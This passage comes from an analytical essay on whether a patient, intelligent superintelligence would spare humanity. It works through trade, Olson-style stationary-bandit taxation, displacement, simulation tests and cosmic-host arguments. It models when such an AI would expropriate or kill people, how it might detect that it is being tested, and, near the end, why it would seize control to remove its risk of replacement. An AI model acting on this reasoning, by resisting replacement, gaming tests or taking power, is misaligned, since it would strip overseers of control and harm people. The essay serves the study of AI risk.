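They explain this as *goal neglect*, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. Lower scorers were more likely to cheat straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which brought them a small immediate gain but lost their partner's trust. Higher scorers were more consistent and, if anything, punished cheating more reliably. The two groups behaved alike in a game where leaving the cooperative outcome brought no immediate gain. This is good evidence for part of the second premise, since the more intelligent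 players were better at giving up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later.

This result is evidence of restraint, but not of concern for others. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, cooperation was mostly low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers.

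The threshold alone can't explain that drop. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48 and P = 25, so the formula gives 2/25, or 0.08, and cooperation was possible in both versions. But a student who cooperates first risks earning only 12 if the partner cheats. If each partner either always cheats or cooperates until someone cheats, and the chance of continuing is 75 percent, cooperating earns more on average when at least 16 percent of partners are cooperators. When the chance of continuing is 50 percent, at least 38 percent must be cooperators. An intelligent player may therefore cheat because it doubts that others will be honest, even when honest trade would benefit everyone.

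The sessions also separated people by ability, and the gaps between students were small compared with those Hall worries about. In other sessions, the researchers mixed the two groups. Higher scorers still cooperated more, and the two groups' earnings drew closer over time, so the higher scorers don't seem to have been exploiting the others. But in a follow-up, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation fell. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. In another game, where players had to settle on one of two outcomes and each preferred a different one, the more intelligent players tried to force their own favourite when the two payoffs were close.

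### Waser's argument

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argues that ethics is the rational way for any goal-seeking agent, including a machine, to get help and avoid interference. Almost any goal is easier to reach with other people's help and harder to reach if they try to stop you, and a sensible community will withhold help from those who harm it. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), Waser recalls that he first made the argument in 2008 in reply to Omohundro, who had warned that AIs might behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. Waser answered that any intelligence with enough foresight would see that ignoring others works only briefly, until they retaliate.

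Waser's argument needs all four conditions: the agent must keep living near the villagers, they must find out what it did, their pitchforks must be able to hurt it, and they must be able to reach it before it leaves with what it took. An agent with foresight can tell whether these conditions hold. Waser's conclusion is reasonable when they do, but when they don't, the agent can see that it has nothing to fear from the villagers.

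*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a recent forum essay, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on retaliation. It compares a superintelligence that turns on others to a cancer, which destroys the body it lives in. A system able to foresee this would have strong reasons to cooperate, because harming others would damage the society that keeps it running. This is a real deterrent as long as the system depends on that society, but it would be weaker for a machine that could maintain its own power supply and hardware.

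Waser reports an objection that Fox and Shulman raised in 2010, that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. He replies that many different minds do better together than one enormous mind, so sociability will "eventually" win whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. This reply relies on the value of others' contributions instead of the fear of punishment, and "eventually" could be a long time. Waser accepts that a badly designed machine could be "sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He thinks that humans' moral sense holds them in check, and that their reasoning often goes against it. He therefore wants designers to give machines moral emotions that the machines cannot remove, including a reluctance to be without equals.

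## When others are too weak to retaliate: trade, dependence and displacement

Waser's villagers are safe only while they can hurt someone with their pitchforks. In a passage from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that *Hume on Resentment* quotes, David Hume imagined a species living among us that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Such creatures could obey us, give up their possessions and resent their position. But Hume thought that our dealings with them wouldn't count as society, which needs some degree of equality, and that the conventions of justice wouldn't protect them.

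Hume added that our humanity should still make us treat these creatures gently. He considered humanity a feeling that reasoning can't replace. Reason tells us which actions help or hurt people, but someone who didn't care what happened to people wouldn't care about the difference. The creatures therefore depend on our concern, and defenders of the first claim need another reason why the strong would spare the weak.

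*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways intelligence might lead to benevolence and concludes that AI designers can't rely on any of them without deliberate work. The simplest is that being kind serves an agent's own interests. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a reference entry that Fox helped to write, says this holds only between agents of roughly equal power. Fox used our treatment of horses as an example in his talk on the subject. Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is growing, but its members protect horses because they care about them, without expecting anything in return.

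An agent might also become lastingly benevolent so that others will trust it. Häggström's paperclip-maker changed its goal because a stronger AI could read its code. Humans, however, would have to judge the motives of a mind far more capable than their own, which could probably fake kindness well.

Lastly, the agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake. As Kant described, people sometimes start helping others for their own advantage and end up caring about them. According to LessWrong's entry, this is unlikely in a powerful AI because, as Dung argued, an agent that changes its goal becomes less likely to achieve the original one. Cannon is less sure, since humans and even existing computer programs have competing goals whose influence changes with the circumstances. That may be true of a superintelligence too, but its goals could then shift away from benevolence as easily as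 towards it.

### Punishment and escape

Thompson accepts much of this pessimism and asks what might still restrain a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. His example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which needs zinc that humans own. He examines four situations, each of which leaves the humans with fewer ways to defend themselves than the one before.

A government can punish theft, for example by fining the superintelligence or limiting its electricity. The superintelligence would gain most by stealing without punishment, less by buying the zinc, and least by stealing and being punished, so it buys the zinc if it believes the threat. Suppose the humans would lose 8 units from a theft. If recovering the zinc and punishing the thief would use up 5 units, they will do it. If it would use up 12, they do better to accept the loss, and a superintelligence that knows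 this will steal. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment were less calculating and gave up some of their own earnings to punish an extortioner. A reputation for doing so could make a threat believable even when the punisher would lose a lot by carrying it out.

Thompson then supposes that the superintelligence is too strong for any government but has equally strong rivals nearby. Each can take what it likes in its own region and nothing from the others. If people can move, a superintelligence that takes everything will drive them to a rival and lose their future output. A patient one would "skim", taking little enough that people stay. It would never pay for the zinc, because skimming brings it more than honest trade does.

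People who can move to a rival's region are safer than people with nowhere to go, as long as the rivals would take less and don't agree among themselves to take everything. The protection also depends on what makes a region valuable. Software engineers who emigrate take most of their productive capacity with them, but if zinc miners left, a superintelligence that could dig the ore itself would lose little.

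### The monopolist's interest in its victims

Thompson next supposes that the superintelligence has no rivals, so people can neither punish it nor escape it. He takes his argument for restraint from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares "roving bandits", who compete to steal whatever they can find, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down as a dictator and collects taxes instead. Roving bandits destroy people's incentive to invest and produce, which leaves little even for the bandits. A secure dictator has an encompassing interest in his territory, so he keeps the peace and provides other public goods that make his subjects more productive.

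Let S be what the superintelligence gains by taking everything now, and s what it gains in each later period after doing so. Let T be what it gains in every period if it taxes people instead. (In the merchants' game, T stood for the gain from cheating.) Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) today, and taking everything is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) for the later periods. Taxing is at least as good when

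T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the superintelligence gives up today by only taxing. If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so δ must be at least about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and taking everything 19. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything 11. The same condition applies when people can flee to rivals, but s is then what the superintelligence can still collect after they leave.

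The ruler must also expect to stay in power. Olson observed that a dictator who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would bring him in that time. Imagine a fishing boat worth 100 that yields 5 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, a dictator who expects to rule for thirty years would collect 150, so he leaves the boat with its owner. One who expects to rule for ten years would collect only 50, so he takes the boat. With the payoffs of 10, 4 and 1, a superintelligence with δ = 0.99 would prefer taxing only if its chance of being replaced in each period were below about 33 percent.

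Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats dictators as profit maximisers, and names Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. The objection is weaker for a machine whose only goal is zinc, since wasting its miners would leave it with less zinc. But an AI with a goal directly about people, such as making everyone follow some doctrine, might give up a lot of output for it.

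Thompson adds that a superintelligence might limit its own power, as some human rulers have done, by fixing its tax rate or promising not to seize property without a proper procedure. Suppose people produce 10 and it takes 40 percent, or 4. If a firm limit of 30 percent encouraged them to produce 16, it would collect 4.8. But this faces the commitment problem, because the superintelligence could take all 16 once people have produced it. They need some reason to believe that it won't. Its patience may be reason enough, but then the promise adds little.

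Permanent taxation is the better of the two outcomes here, but people still hand over part of what they make and get nothing in return. The superintelligence only has to leave them enough to keep producing. Thompson himself extends the argument to enslavement. He describes a "rational slave-owner" that would give its slaves food, health care and education if these raised the total it could extract from them. He thinks this protects them against "gratuitous cruelty", because torture tends to reduce output.

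If some form of cruelty raised output, though, the same reasoning would favour it. People too old or ill to work would also have little protection, because the superintelligence would gain by feeding them only if that made the others work better. An encompassing interest may keep most people alive, but the second premise requires much more than that. The agent still harms people all the time, and it continues because doing so serves its long-term interest.

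### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is a superintelligence that can take from people only once and so has no stake in their future output. This could happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc and none could count on being there later. His model comes from the economist Peter Leeson's research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

The humans move first. If they produce a large amount of zinc for sale, the superintelligence will steal all of it, so they produce only what they need. The superintelligence can steal this small amount, ignore the humans, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so if it is patient enough, it pays. Suppose zinc delivered later is worth 6 to it, and ignoring the humans to do something else is worth 4.5. Paying in advance is worthwhile if its discount factor for the wait is at least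 4.5/6, or 0.75. The humans then keep their promise, because otherwise the superintelligence would take what little they have.

Surprisingly, a patient superintelligence leaves the humans as well off here as they were with a government to protect them, even though they can't punish it for stealing. They do badly only when it is too impatient to pay, and then they live at subsistence level. Thompson nevertheless describes their position as getting worse with each case.

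The result depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, the superintelligence can't take back its payment when it collects the zinc. That is reasonable if it paid with medicine that people have already used, but if it paid with machinery, it could take both the machinery and the zinc. The model also leaves out the possibility of using threats to make people produce. The superintelligence can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it may be able to force people to mine it, as slave-owners forced people to work.

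### When people are in the way

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. This conclusion assumes that s is smaller than T, meaning that the superintelligence collects less in later periods if it takes everything now. In his model this is true because people who have lost everything produce less zinc. But a superintelligence might have other uses for the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and s should include whatever it could make with them.

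Thompson doesn't work through this possibility, but it is easy to check with his condition. If S stays at 10 and T at 4, the patience needed for restraint rises with s:

| Gain in each period after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which taxing is as good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | none below 1 |

The superintelligence could tax a valley of farmers 4 a year, or it could seize their stores and equipment for 10 this year, cover the fields with solar panels, and gain 6 in every later year. At δ = 0.5, seizing is worth 16 to it and taxing is worth 8. At δ = 0.99, the values are 604 and 400. The superintelligence displaces the farmers in both cases, and its advantage from doing so grows from 8 to 204 as it becomes more patient. It needs no hostility towards them, just as humans needed none towards the gorillas. It might leave some of them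 on slopes where solar panels work badly, but only until it found a better use for the slopes.

There is some evidence for this pattern among humans. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when mass killings are likely and compares the model with data on countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts them where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labour is not very productive, and the data confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds. A government that lives on oil revenue loses less by killing people than one that lives on what those people produce. In the model, polarisation and limits on how the groups could share the resource income also made killings more likely, so low productivity is only part of the explanation.

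Thompson discusses a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that the victims could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way. But they may not have enough to offer. Suppose the superintelligence gains 100 by covering farmland with solar panels, and everything the farmers can offer is worth 50 to it. The farmers can't buy it off, even if losing the land will kill them. If it can take what they are offering, they have even less to bargain with.

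### Comparative advantage

People would have more to offer if a superintelligence still needed their work. Thompson thinks it might, even if it were better than humans at producing zinc, because of *comparative advantage*. This is the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch, so Freedonia is better at both. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But in the time Freedonia takes to make 10 hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to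 make 10 hot dogs. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still get the food they wanted, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

In the same way, a superintelligence might leave zinc mining to humans because it could use its own time for something far more valuable. The calculation is correct, but it compares trading with leaving each other alone, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this assumes each side is free to refuse and provide for itself. A dictator of England who had conquered Portugal would still want each country to do the work it was relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese gained from this would depend on what he wanted for them. A slave-owner could likewise use comparative advantage to decide which jobs to give the slaves without freeing them.

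The hot dog example also assumes that both countries' workers stay alive. Yudkowsky replies that it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. Suppose a person needs food, space and energy that the superintelligence could use to make something worth 10, and the person's most valuable work is worth 7 to it. It then loses 3 by keeping the person. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. Their labour did not prevent this decline. The number has since recovered to about 6.65 million, apparently because, as another commenter says, people enjoy riding.

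The cost of keeping people alive might also fall. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, a forum post that criticises hopeful uses of Ricardo's principle, mentions technology that could produce food more cheaply or make human bodies smaller. If a person's upkeep fell from 10 to 5, work worth 7 would cover it. But the commenter worries that people would then face pressure to change themselves into whatever was cheapest to keep.

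Cheaper substitutes for human labour may be a more serious threat. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that a radiologist should handle the difficult judgements because the computing power an AI would need for them could diagnose thousands of other scans. This argument works while computing power is scarce, but *Comparative advantage and AI* objects that people can keep building more of it and running more copies of an AI. Suppose an hour of a superintelligence's time is worth 100 in research, and either it or a person could clean a pipe in an hour. If it can't get more computing time, it would pay a person up to 100 for the job. If it can build and run another machine for 3 an hour, it would pay the person at most 3.

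A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that it would make more sense to get rid of the humans and use their resources to run more AIs. This assumes that AI is a perfect and cheaper substitute for human workers. Another commenter calls that a big "if", because being better at a narrowly defined job is not enough. That is a fair reply about the near future. Some human work may also keep its value because people prefer to get it from other people, as they might with therapy or handmade furniture, but a superintelligence that wants only paperclips would have no use for therapy or furniture.

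### Why humans don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this comparison misses the reason, which is that we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do many things that we would pay for, such as cleaning pipes or chasing away other insects. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and that they might work for $5. For that, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a person could. We can't get this work by force, because attacking the ants would get us only dead ants and some dirt.

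A superintelligence could talk to us, so this obstacle would disappear. Grace argues that even simple messages make trade possible. If we could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain, even though the ants would have no special skill to sell. Humans could likewise agree to move out of a superintelligence's way. This would be a gentler form of displacement, but it would require somewhere for humans to go that the superintelligence did not also want.

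*Comparative advantage and AI* replies in the comments that ants wouldn't understand our instructions even if they had a language, and that humans might be equally unable to understand a superintelligence's. This seems too strong for simple jobs, and Grace had already answered that two parties can trade without sharing all their concepts. The other reply is better. Ants would have something to sell because humans can't build reliable robots that small, but a superintelligence could probably build whatever it needed. Grace accepts that we may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but she doubts that this will happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

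Another commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that poor coordination is the usual obstacle to trade, however unequal the parties' power. The commenter says humans would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood if they stopped biting us, and that this would be cheaper than exterminating them. Someone answers that we may soon be able to kill every mosquito. The commenter replies that better technology could make stored blood cheaper too, so we would have to compare the two costs. The argument is a good correction to the idea that the strong always destroy the weak. But we would give up only some blood to make peace with mosquitoes. Humans occupy land and use energy that a superintelligence may want, so leaving them in place would deprive it of those resources every year, while it would have to remove them only once.

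The commenters also disagree about Native Americans. One points out that European colonists traded with them widely for furs and deerskins, and that wampum, their shell beads, was sometimes legal money in Massachusetts. The post's author answers that the trade was small compared with the theft. Both can be right, in which case trade doesn't protect the weaker side very well, because a colonist could profit from buying a people's furs one year and taking their land some years later.

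A superintelligence might also give up very little by leaving humanity alone. Yudkowsky calculates that if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and points out that being rich doesn't mean Arnault would give it to you. A superintelligence that valued only paperclips would close the gap to make slightly more of them, but one that cared about people even a little would probably leave it open.

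## Restraint from uncertainty about unseen or stronger parties

A superintelligence that values only paperclips could have a selfish reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, because even if it dominates everyone it can see, it can't be sure that nobody stronger exists. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks that someone stronger probably does. His "cosmic host" is whoever has the most influence over the universe as a whole, such as older civilisations in distant galaxies, the operators of a simulation that we live in, or a god. If the host has norms, a new superintelligence has a selfish reason to follow them, because the host may later treat it according to how it behaved.

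### The cost of sparing

Suppose that sparing humanity costs an agent a share c of its resources. With probability q, someone later rewards it with an extra share g. If the agent simply wants as many resources as possible, sparing pays on average when

qg > c.

For a reward of 1 percent, the agent breaks even at these odds:

| Share of resources given up (c) | Chance of reward needed (q) |
|---|---|
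| 4.5 parts in ten billion (the gap for sunlight) | 1 in 22 million |
| One millionth | 1 in 10,000 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 10 |
| One hundredth | Certainty |

The argument for restraint depends mostly on how little the agent gives up. An agent that had to give up a tenth of its resources would refuse even if it were certain of the reward. Patience also matters because the reward may come very late. If it comes after a thousand years and the agent has a yearly discount factor δ of 0.99, leaving the gap for sunlight is worthwhile only if the chance of reward is at least about 1 in 1,000, and giving up a millionth of its resources is not worthwhile even if the reward is certain.

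Turchin (2021) makes a calculation of this kind in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he hopes AI systems will read. He puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at 0.5 or more, the chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour at 0.1, and the chance that the test is mainly about violence towards its creators at 0.1. Multiplied together, these give at least 0.005. An AI that fails the test loses everything, so g is 1. Turchin estimates that treating humans well would take under a millionth of the AI's resources, so the expected gain is at least 5,000 times what the AI gives up. His probabilities are rough guesses, but sparing humans would still be worthwhile if their product were a thousand times too high.

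An AI that has only just become powerful may give up much more by showing restraint. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares points out that living things contain a lot of energy. He recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. Yudkowsky adds in *Transcript*, a podcast interview, that an AI could start colonising space slightly earlier if it used up the energy on the Earth's surface first.

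People might also try to switch the AI off. If leaving them alone carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of this, c is at least a thousandth, and a 1 percent reward would need odds of at least 1 in 10 to outweigh it. Turchin accepts that young AIs are the most dangerous. He replies that an AI which still needs people to run its power stations would lose its power supply if it killed them, while one that no longer needs them is probably already too strong for them to stop. That would make the dangerous period short, but an AI could still kill people during it.

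### Stronger agents who judge its record

A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* suggests that a superintelligence might spare humans if other superintelligences could find out how it treated them. The commenter asks, by analogy, whether Bernard Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. Humans will have created the superintelligence, so if it harmed them, others might conclude that it betrays those who help it. They could hold this against it without caring about humans, because they would only be deciding whether to trust it in a deal. The commenter thinks it might take the AI millions of years to make sure that no such superintelligences exist, and by then it would control so much of space that the Earth's resources would hardly matter to it.

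Turchin compares the AI to a hitchhiker in a puzzle from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and would take him to town if he paid on arrival. Once there, the man has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. The ride stands for the existence humans give the AI, and the fare stands for the good treatment it owes them in return. If later drivers can find out whether the hitchhiker paid, he has a selfish reason to pay.

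Other commenters doubt that a judge would see it this way. One says that a superintelligence would regard humans as a type of rock, incapable of negotiating. Similarly, we don't usually distrust a business partner for eating chickens, which can't negotiate either. Another commenter suggests that the AI would only have cheated someone who cooperates with everybody regardless. This is partly right, since people are building AI without waiting for any assurance that it will cooperate in return. The best reply in the comments is that a judge might be wary of the AI for fear of one day looking equally helpless to it.

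The judge also needs to find out what the AI did. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, notes that distant civilisations may be able to verify one another's conduct only where their territories meet. An AI could kill everyone on Earth and blame a plague, or spare one pleasant village to mislead visitors. Some civilisations may also hide from strangers or take no interest in them.

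Even a well-informed host might reward something other than restraint. Bostrom allows that the host's norms could give more weight to civilisations with more power or energy. He also considers that most AIs might end up with the same goal when their makers fail to give them the intended values. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might prefer a newcomer that had also escaped human control.

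Let r be the chance that someone gives the same reward g for destroying humanity. Sparing then pays when

(q − r)g > c.

If q is 10 in 10,000, r is 9 in 10,000 and g is 1 percent, the left-hand side is one millionth. That is still about 2,000 times the gap for sunlight, so a slight lean towards mercy would be enough. If r is larger than q, however, the agent has a reason to kill people even if it gets nothing from their land or energy.

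Turchin answers that an AI can reverse a decision to spare humanity but not a decision to kill everybody. He therefore advises AIs to put off irreversible acts at least until they have finished improving themselves and explored the whole universe. This is a good argument for waiting, but it protects people only while the AI has something left to learn that might change its decision.

### A test in a simulation

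A stronger party might already be watching. Turchin credits Rolf Nelson with a 2007 proposal to make rogue AIs doubt that their world is real. People would promise now that if they ever build a friendly AI, it will simulate the rogue AIs that could have arisen instead and switch off any that destroy the simulated humans. A real rogue AI couldn't tell whether it was simulated.

A rogue AI could conclude that it is probably simulated even if people were unlikely to build the friendly AI that would simulate it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people build the friendly AI, which would then run 1,000 simulated copies of a particular rogue AI, and a 99 percent chance that they build the real rogue instead. On average, there would be 10 simulated rogues and 0.99 real ones. A rogue that thinks it is equally likely to be any of them would put the chance that it is simulated at about 91 percent.

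*A neglected alignment strategy* bases a similar conclusion on ordinary safety testing. It argues that any civilisation able to build a superintelligence would first test it in many simulations, so an AI that seems free should suspect it is still being tested.

Turchin reports Donald Hobson's objection that if an AI values only real paperclips, nothing it does inside a simulation matters to it, including getting itself switched off. It should therefore act as if its world is real, because it can achieve something only if that is true. In the formula, g is then zero, even if q is 91 percent.

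Turchin replies that developers may release only the AIs that pass, so an AI that fails a test would lose the chance to make real paperclips after its release. The testers could also offer to make real paperclips for every copy that behaves well. Either reply makes g positive again, though the second works only if the testers have resources to spare and keep their word.

The AI must also find the story credible. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, grants that a paperclip maximiser might give little weight to simulations and other far-fetched possibilities. If an agent acted on every tiny chance of a huge reward, anyone could control it by making up a bigger one. Turchin answers that the chance of living in a simulation isn't tiny. But simulations could have many purposes, and his argument requires one that rewards kindness to humans. He estimates the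 chance of that at 0.005, and an AI might put it much lower. The AI would also know that people who want to survive have a reason to spread such stories, whether or not they are true.

Soares (as So8res) argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that clever reasoning of this kind won't make a superintelligence give in. Matolcsi (2024) disagrees in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Part of the dispute is whether the AI could tell a simulation from reality. A mature superintelligence might work out what real worlds are like and notice the simulators' mistakes. Turchin expects a young AI to be easier to simulate and worse at recognising a simulation, so the argument may be strongest when the AI would give up the most by sparing people.

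If the AI becomes certain that nobody is testing it, this reason for restraint disappears. Bostrom makes a similar point about our descendants in his paper on the cosmic host. Some prudential reasons to follow the host's norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation might no longer have.

### Similar reasoners elsewhere

An agent might also spare the weak because it expects others like itself to make the same choice. In the merchants' game, Anna earned more in a single exchange by cheating, whatever Ben did. Suppose Ben thinks so much like Anna that he makes the same choice with probability p. Her expected payoff is 3p if she is honest and 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p, if she cheats. Honesty is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent, even if the two never meet again.

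This reasoning treats Anna's choice as evidence of Ben's. Many philosophers reject it, because her choice doesn't affect his, and whatever he has decided, she gains 1 or 2 by cheating. Those who accept it can apply it to agents that will never have any contact. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes a version called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents that make decisions in much the same way. An agent that helps the others reach their goals then has evidence that they are helping it reach its own. The more alike their reasoning is, the more cooperation the argument supports, so it fails for minds that reason in unrelated ways.

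Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would reason like this. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that even if such reasoning is best by its own standard, the agents who use it won't necessarily acquire the most resources. Agents that reason differently may come to dominate their surroundings.

Soares warns against assuming that agents who reason this way are generally friendly. A paperclip maximiser would have a motive to help other powerful AIs because they could make paperclips for it in return, but the humans at its mercy have nothing comparable to offer. They benefit only if some of those distant AIs care about humans and the maximiser expects those AIs to make it more paperclips if it spares the humans in its power.

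The strength of this incentive depends on how common such humane AIs are. Suppose there is one for every 1,000 paperclip maximisers, all with equal resources, and it spends 1 percent of its resources making paperclips for them. Each maximiser then gains the equivalent of 1/100,000 of its resources, ten times the millionth it gives up to spare its humans. With one humane AI for every million maximisers, each gains only 1 part in 100 million. That is more than a maximiser would give up by leaving the gap for sunlight, but less than the millionth.

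Defenders can describe this payment as insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will be able to control their AI could all gain from an agreement that the successful will pay to save the rest. A careful civilisation may not want to share the risks of a reckless one, just as a homeowner might not want to share fire insurance with someone who smokes in bed. Charging the reckless one a higher premium could solve that problem. But the successful would still have to keep paying after they knew they no longer needed the insurance.

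Bostrom's 2014 paper proposes building an AI that wants something from distant AIs. In his example, it wants each of them to make a "cookie", which could be a small data file that costs them almost nothing. They make it in return for some influence over what our AI does, and those that are friendly to humans use this influence to help us. If U<sub>1</sub> is how well the AI achieves its main goal and U<sub>2</sub> is the fraction of alien AIs that make the cookie, its total value is roughly

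U = U<sub>1</sub>(1 + γU<sub>2</sub>),

where γ sets how much the cookies matter. Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximiser with 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies and a γ of 0.1. He says that it would trade away up to 10<sup>9</sup> galaxies to persuade 1 percent of the alien AIs to make cookies. If the aliens capture 1 percent of this, 1 percent of them are at all friendly to humans, and friendliness has 1 percent of the say among those, humans still get a thousand galaxies. His formula actually gives 10<sup>11</sup> × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10<sup>8</sup>, which leaves humans a hundred. That is still vastly more than the Earth.

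The scheme could fail if many AIs wanted the same cookies, because each might leave it to the others to trade for them. Bostrom suggests that the AI should value only cookies made specifically for trade with it. Even then, somebody would have to build the desire for cookies into the AI, so the scheme gives little reason to expect that a capable agent without this desire would spare anyone.

### What sparing would amount to

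Even a small share could be generous, since Turchin calculates that a millionth of a galaxy's resources would give humanity the energy of about 100,000 stars. But the agent has a reason to choose whichever treatment earns the reward with the fewest resources. Leaving a gap for sunlight would preserve the Earth, but Yudkowsky notes that keeping everyone's body running would take only 100 watts a person, or about 800 gigawatts in all. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

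Turchin estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity would take about 10 tons of material per person. This is less than 1 part in 100 billion of the easily reached solid matter in the inner solar system. Once people had moved there, the AI could take the Earth apart. Turchin also suggests that an AI that has to destroy civilisation could first copy people's minds, then recreate the Earth when resources are easier to obtain. A judge might accept either arrangement, though many people would regard the second as death.

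Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay worry that people might live as pets, with no say over their future, or suffer fates worse than death. Turchin replies that torturing people would spoil their value in a later trade. This argument works only if the buyer wants them to be happy.

An AI that cares even a little about people might spare them even if it doesn't expect an unseen party to judge it. One commenter cites an argument from the researcher Paul Christiano that superintelligences might care slightly about us, and others point out that Arnault has given about 0.1 percent of his wealth to charity. In the interview, Yudkowsky says that getting an AI to care a tiny amount would be as hard as getting it to care fully. Another commenter doubts that a tiny amount would be enough, because an AI might pay a dollar for someone's survival but not the price of a place in a space habitat.

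In one version of the bargain, Turchin asks for at least a thousandth of the AI's resources. An AI that gave up exactly that much would keep the other 99.9 percent. People may have lost their homes, their independence and nearly all of their future when the AI took those resources, but it would have no reason to regret this as long as its judges were satisfied.

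## Why a long view can favour taking power

A patient agent gives weight to lasting gains as well as to later losses. Control over other people, or over things they need, can keep benefiting the agent for as long as it holds that control.

Suppose the shopkeeper, who earns 1 a week, can pay a corrupt official 5 to close the only other shop in town. From next week on, she would earn 1.5. In general, if control costs c now and raises every later payoff from 1 to m, it is worthwhile when

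δ(m − 1)/(1 − δ) > c.

This is the same as δ > c/(c + m − 1), which here is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. At δ = 0.9, the extra earnings are worth 4.5 to her, so she leaves her rival alone. At δ = 0.99, they are worth 49.5, so she ruins him.

When the same shopkeeper could cheat all her customers for 10, she stayed honest at any δ above 0.9. Ruining her competitor therefore takes only a little more patience than staying honest with her customers. Her customers can punish her by leaving, but a competitor whose shop has closed can do little to her.

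The attempt could also fail. Suppose the bribe works with probability p, and otherwise she loses her own shop for good. She then earns pm on average in each later week, so the bribe can be worthwhile only if pm is above 1. With m = 1.5, p must be above two-thirds. At p = 0.9, the threshold for δ rises only to about 0.93. At p = 0.6, no δ is high enough to make the bribe worthwhile, and a more patient shopkeeper has more to lose. A long view therefore favours seizing control mainly when the agent is likely to succeed, and greater intelligence could make success more likely.

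Control may also protect an agent from replacement. At δ = 0.99, a 40 percent risk of replacement in each period reduced the value of an endless income of 1 per period to about 2.5. If the agent could cut the risk to 1 percent, the same income would be worth about 50. It would therefore give up as much as about 48 to gain control, even if control brought no other benefit. So the risk of replacement weakens restraint and also gives an agent that cares about the distant future a strong reason to remove that risk.

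### When an agent leaves a region alone

Omohundro made the general case in words, and called the tendencies to survive, keep one's goals and gather resources "drives".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to prove part of this. They model the universe as a set of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, which may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values only the final state of each region, and it chooses the plan with the highest total value across regions. It loses nothing by waiting, so it is as patient as an agent can be.

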